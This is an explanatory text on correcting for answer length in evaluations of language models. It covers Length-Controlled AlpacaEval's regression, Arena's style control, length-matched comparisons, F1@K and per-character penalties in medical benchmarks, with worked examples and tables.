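If a judge prefers long answers, the win rate of a model trained to write less may fall even if its answers have improved. Length control means estimating how answers would compare if they were equally long. Analysts can make that estimate from existing judgments, as Scale AI did for Showdown, or have judges compare answers of similar length.

### Setting the length term to zero

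The best-known statistical version of length-controlled evaluation comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the fixed opponent. For each prompt, it gave a probability that the other model's answer was better than its own, and the other model's win rate was the average of those probabilities. The leaderboard's designers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown similar biases in the data the designers analysed. But once developers were competing on the leaderboard, wordy models could benefit from the judge's preference for longer answers far more than seemed likely with human judges.

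The researchers asked what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the opponent's. They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with one term for the model, one for length and one for the prompt:

P(model wins) = σ( s + w × tanh(d / sd) + c × h )

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The strength s is the model's advantage over the opponent. In the length term, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the opponent's, sd is the standard deviation of those differences, and w is a weight estimated from the data. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. h measures how hard the prompt is to win against this opponent, and c measures how strongly that affects this model. For example, GPT-4 Turbo might be much better at coding than at other tasks, which would make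 coding prompts hard to win against it at any length.

The researchers estimated the difficulty of each prompt once, using all the models together. They then fitted s, w and c separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard leaves the older scores unchanged. The weight w is estimated from differences between prompts, and it is positive if a model wins more often on the prompts where it wrote much more than its opponent.

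The second step is to delete the length term, recalculate the win probability for every prompt and average the results. Suppose a model has a strength of 0.2 and a length weight of 1.05, and its answer to a prompt of average difficulty (h = 0) is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.8, and the total of 1.0 gives a raw win rate of 73%. Without the length term, the total is 0.2 and the win rate is 55%. If the answer had been two standard deviations longer, the raw rate would have risen only to 77%, and the adjusted rate would still be 55%.

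The adjusted figure keeps two properties of a win rate. The opponent scores 50% against itself, and if one model beats another 55% of the time, the other wins 45%. Dividing the win rate by length would break both properties.

### Telling models to be brief or wordy

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told six models either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. A good measure should give the same model similar scores under both instructions. The table shows win rates in per cent for five of the models.

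| Model | Brief: raw | Brief: adjusted | Standard: raw | Standard: adjusted | Detailed: raw | Detailed: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

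The adjustment worked well for GPT-4 Turbo, where the gap between brief and detailed answers shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral, where it almost vanished. It did much less for the others. Claude 2.1's gap fell only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. After adjustment, Claude 2.1 scored 4.9 points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 when both answered normally, but matched it when told to be detailed.

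The researchers report that the spread across the three instructions fell from 25% to 10%. They measure the spread relative to each model's average, and the adjustment raised the averages of the weaker models, so part of the fall comes from those higher averages. The remaining gaps may partly reflect real differences in quality. A model instructed to be brief may leave out something useful, and a measure that ignored this would overrate brief answers.

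### Closer agreement with Arena

The researchers also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. The length adjustment raised the Spearman correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any automatic benchmark they knew of. An improvement that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

Arena's voters also tend to choose longer answers, so removing the effect of length should have moved the judge's choices away from theirs unless the judge favoured length more than they did. It seems to have done so with models tuned to score well with automatic judges. GPT-4's June 2023 version averaged 1,140 characters per answer, against 2,049 for the opponent, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and its rank by 20 places. A model from the company Snorkel, built on an open Mistral model,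 averaged 2,616 characters. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, almost level with GPT-4's, and it lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues found the largest falls among open models that had gone through RLHF, which fits the idea that their developers had exploited the judge's bias.

Agreement with Arena shows only that a judge ranks models as voters do. If voters reward padding or miss errors, a judge that agreed with them perfectly would do the same. The researchers acknowledge this, and chose Arena because it was the largest public source of human judgments.

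They also tried two simpler corrections. One averages a model's win rate on prompts where its answer was longer than the opponent's with its win rate on prompts where it was shorter. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Both correlated slightly less well with Arena, at 0.95 and 0.96, and both left a spread of 15% across the brief, standard and detailed instructions.

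### Style control on Arena

Arena then made a similar adjustment to its own rankings. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the research group that ran the site at the time set out to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. It added terms for answer length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the probability that A beats B depends on

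sA − sB + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each g is a weight estimated from the votes. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then rescales so that the four weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens it is 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 20 / 60, or 0.33, about 17 times as large. A reader would hardly notice 20 extra tokens in the first pair, but in the second pair they double the answer. In Scale's formula and in AlpacaEval's, both pairs have the same difference of 20 tokens.

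Length turned out to matter far more than formatting.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When LMSYS left length out, the weights on formatting were roughly two to four times as large. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so those weights included some of the effect of length. If the rescaling puts each feature in units of its standard deviation, a weight of 0.249 on length means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins about 56% of the time. Soumik's LLM judges, by contrast, mostly reacted more to formatting than to length. The results aren't directly comparable, since he held the content fixed and Arena's voters saw answers that also differed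 in content.

The adjustment moved several well-known models. The table shows their places in the overall ranking of mid-2024, where models could tie.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
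| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini fell the most and Claude 3 Opus rose the most. The group writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model stayed in sixth place overall and climbed only from fourth to third on hard prompts. Adjusting for formatting alone moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone, even though the weights on formatting were small. A model's rank depends on how consistently it differs from its rivals as well as on how much voters care about the difference.

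Arena later added emojis and emotional tone to the formula. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these adjustments, xAI's Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that version of Maverick for human preference, so its appeal to voters seems to have come partly from its style.

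### How Arena adjusts its rankings now

Arena, formerly LMArena, still uses style control and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. According to its *FAQ*, the company uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because style terms are easy to add. The leaderboard code, *Arena-Rank*, is public and includes style control, so outsiders can check the calculation. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the weights on style were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

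According to an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affects votes differently when models answer from a web search, so the company made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. The wording implies that the adjusted ranking was already the default for ordinary chat. The difference also suggests that a length weight from one kind of question may not be suitable for correcting another.

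In May 2026, Arena added terms for two more biases. It had begun turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Correcting for left and right is much safer than correcting for length, because an answer's side of the screen has nothing to do with its content, so the correction can't remove credit for a better answer.

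### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, doubted that judges reward length itself. They proposed that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from offensive language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with length. They measured it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the prompt.

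In a test of this idea, GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers under different instructions and then judged them against its ordinary answers. Answers written to be illogical, contradictory, offensive or biased, with about the same information mass, had win rates well below 50%. Lengthy answers full of unrelated detail also had win rates below 50%, as did the same answer pasted three times in a row. Detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, and concise answers lost to them.

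GPT-4 Turbo therefore rewarded extra text that added something new, but not all extra text. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 usually rejected a list that repeated itself. However, entropy does not distinguish true information from false. An invented study adds as much to an answer's information mass as a real one, and it lowers the answer's desirability only if the judge notices that it is invented.

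Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval in which GPT-4 wrote opponent answers to the same prompts in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each answer with an opponent from the same band, so analysts don't need to estimate the effect of length afterwards.

In one example, the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a model's rambling answer of several hundred words to a shorter comparison answer from AlpacaEval, while human raters preferred the shorter one. When the comparison answer was about as long as the model's, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed.

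The researchers also collected human judgments for both versions of the test. The table shows GPT-4's win rate, in per cent, when it was told to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant, logical and accurate (the "enhanced" instruction).

| | Concise | Detailed | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opponent: people | 10.8 | 61.6 | 66.7 |
| Original opponent: GPT-4 judge | 16.0 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
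| Original opponent: GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | 35.2 | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| Matched opponent: people | 29.6 | 56.0 | 58.9 |
| Matched opponent: GPT-4 judge | 28.4 | 55.4 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would choose if the answers were equally long, so it is better compared with people's choices at matched length. Those gaps are 5.6 points for concise answers, 1.9 for detailed ones and 9.5 for enhanced ones. The researchers conclude that the metric has inherent problems because it was up to 24 points away from people's choices on the same pairs, but the answers in those pairs differed in length.

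The length-controlled score rates the enhanced answers no better than GPT-4's ordinary ones, while people preferred them to opposing answers of similar length 59% of the time. If the human raters were right, the formula removed a real improvement along with the length bonus. But GPT-4 may write worse when it has to hit a word count, which would make the length-matched answers easier to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or shortening an answer can change its quality.

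Matching by band is also approximate, because a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one. That may be why the concise answers still lost about 70% of the time.

The matched test gives a useful estimate of how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. DPO lengthened the answers of three Tülu 2 models by about 80 words on average and raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the original opponent. Against matched opponents, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Length therefore accounted for about a third of the smallest model's gain and about a sixth of the largest model's, though GPT-4 was the only judge.

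### A target length for factual answers

Evaluators of factual accuracy have the opposite problem. Factual precision tends to favour short answers, because a model can reach 100% by stating one fact it is sure of. LongFact, a test of open-ended factual answers, therefore uses a measure called F1@K. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall based on the length that people prefer. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

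P = S / (S + N)

R = S / K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims a reader is assumed to want. Each additional true claim raises the score until the response has K of them. After that, more true claims add almost nothing, and false ones still lower precision.

Which answer scores higher depends on K. In the earlier example, a 100-word answer has 12 claims, 94.5% of them true, and a 500-word answer has 60 claims, 90.5% of them true.

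| | Precision | F1@10 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | 97% | 30% |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 95% | 88% |

The short answer is slightly better for a reader who wants ten facts but far worse for one who wants 64. In *HalluLens*, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at both K = 64 (95.0) and K = 178 (66.4). Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision (92.8%) but scored only 73.5 at K = 64, presumably because it wrote less.

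An advantage of F1@K over the adjusted win rates is that it doesn't depend on a reader's impression. In LongFact, a language model checks each claim with Google searches. Padding that states no facts doesn't change the score, so a developer who cares about wasted reading time needs another measure. The score also counts irrelevant true facts towards the target.

### A price per character in medical answers

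HealthBench Professional, the set of clinical questions that OpenAI published in 2026, adjusts for length by subtracting points. The formula appears in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a paper on a medical language model:

adjusted score = s − c × (ℓ − 2,000)

Here s is the share of rubric points the answer earned, ℓ is the length of the final answer in characters (excluding hidden reasoning), and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 2,000 characters, about 350 words, keeps its score. On a 0–100 scale, each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.94 points, and a 1,000-character answer gains 2.94 points. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the adjustment applies to every graded answer before averaging, and only the final average has to stay within the normal range of scores.

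The adjustment resembles the per-token length penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO. It makes sense for rubric grading, because a grader checking a list of criteria has no reason to mark an answer down for unnecessary text unless a criterion mentions it, and HealthBench Professional has few criteria per question.

The value of c can change which model ranks first. *KMed-31B Technical Report* also applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original HealthBench, with a c of 0.0000784, nearly three times as high. It gives adjusted scores and approximate average lengths for KMed-31B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in non-thinking mode. The unadjusted scores below are calculated from those figures.

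| Test and model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional: KMed-31B | 4,400 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| Professional: GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,100 | 62.3 | 59.1 |
| Hard: KMed-31B | 4,100 | 41.7 | 25.3 |
| Hard: GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 | 38.9 | 41.2 |

On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about three points before the length adjustment and trails it by 16 after. Whether KMed-31B is the better model on this benchmark depends almost entirely on how large the penalty per 1,000 characters should be. With the smaller penalty from HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol would still lead, but only by about four points.

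*MDIA* (2026), a paper on a system of several AI agents that answers clinical questions, disputes this kind of correction. It reports that valid clinical answers often run to 2,000–3,000 characters. The system's answers averaged 4,383 characters until its developers instructed it to write less. The change raised its score when GPT-5.4 was the grader and lowered it when Gemini 2.5 Pro was. The developers had an interest in a gentler correction, since the formula deducts about seven points at 4,383 characters. But the disagreement between graders is a fair reason to doubt that a single length penalty reflects quality for all of them.

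The same paper suggests asking clinicians how length relates to quality, testing whether the relationship is linear, and not penalizing the length of references and appendices that help a reader check the answer. The last suggestion fits the earlier finding that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

### Credit that a longer answer has earned

Each of these corrections treats at least some of the benefit of length as unearned. Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable route by which a model influences the judge, and they remove all the influence that passes through it. This also removes some of the credit for useful content, since adding a warning about cold remedies, for example, makes an answer longer.

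Suppose a model answers 800 prompts. On 400 of them, its answers are as long as the opponent's and win 50% of the time. On the other 400, it adds a paragraph that makes the answer one standard deviation longer, and wins 70% of the time. Its raw win rate is 60%. A regression with a length term would estimate the model's strength as zero and attribute the whole difference to length, so the adjusted win rate would be 50%. This result would be the same whether the extra paragraphs were apologies and repetition or each contained a warning the asker needed, because the votes and lengths are identical in both cases.

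This is a practical worry for medical questions. *Cura 1T* (2026), a paper on a healthcare model, reports that most of the base model's failures on HealthBench came from leaving out required points, and few came from breaking a rule that carried a penalty. A model can fix an omission only by writing more or by cutting something else. But rubrics already reward coverage heavily, and Mahmoud and colleagues and Ryu and colleagues found that models trained on them wrote bloated answers that strong judges disliked, so some length penalty is reasonable. Deciding how large it should be requires evidence about what readers need, which scores and character counts can't provide.

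Dubois and colleagues list as one limitation their assumption that people want to compare answers as if they were equally long. A developer deciding whether a new training method improved a model's content has good reason to ignore length. But someone choosing a chatbot will get its answers at their actual length, so the raw win rate is closer to what she wants to know. Publishing both rankings, as Arena does, lets each of them use the right one. If a model ranks well only on the raw list, it is worth checking what its extra words contain.

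### Causes that nobody measured

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality in ways it hasn't measured. It gives the example of a model that explains its steps on a reasoning question. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better, in which case the formula would attribute to length some of the effect of sound reasoning. Arena repeated the warning when it extended the adjustment to tone and emojis.

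A bias can also remain because its cause isn't measured. Until Arena added tone to its formula, any advantage a model gained from a cheerful manner counted towards its strength. The same could be true of a confident manner, which Surge AI blamed for the win of one of the wrong answers on Arena.

LMSYS planned randomised trials to get around the problem. Randomising length would prevent a model's reasons for writing more from affecting the result, but it wouldn't fully separate length from content. If researchers randomly tell a model to write 100 or 400 words, the longer answers will contain more information as well as more words, and the trial will measure the effect of both. Researchers can isolate length only by padding answers, which makes the answers artificial.

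Length-controlled scores can also still be gamed, although Dubois and colleagues built in a safeguard that reduces the gain from one kind of manipulation.

### Mistakes that stay hidden at equal length

Adjusting preference scores for length doesn't make a judge more likely to notice an error. The rater in the earlier arithmetic had time to check only five claims and caught 10% of the errors in a 40-claim answer. She would still catch 10% if the competing answer also had 40 claims. Matching the lengths is an improvement because it stops the longer answer from gaining extra points for unchecked claims, but it doesn't give her time to check more of them.

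If the long paracetamol answer, which wrongly gives a two-hour gap between doses, is compared with an equally long answer that gives the correct four-hour gap, the length term is zero and the formula doesn't change the vote. A rater who missed the error will see two equally good answers and choose for some other reason. If the long answer is compared with the two-sentence answer, the formula removes its bonus for length, but it would remove the same amount from a long answer with the correct gap.

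The per-character length penalty in HealthBench Professional has the same limit. The medical errors that Farrow and colleagues planted barely changed an answer's length, so the penalty would have lowered the scores of the original and the flawed copy by almost the same amount.
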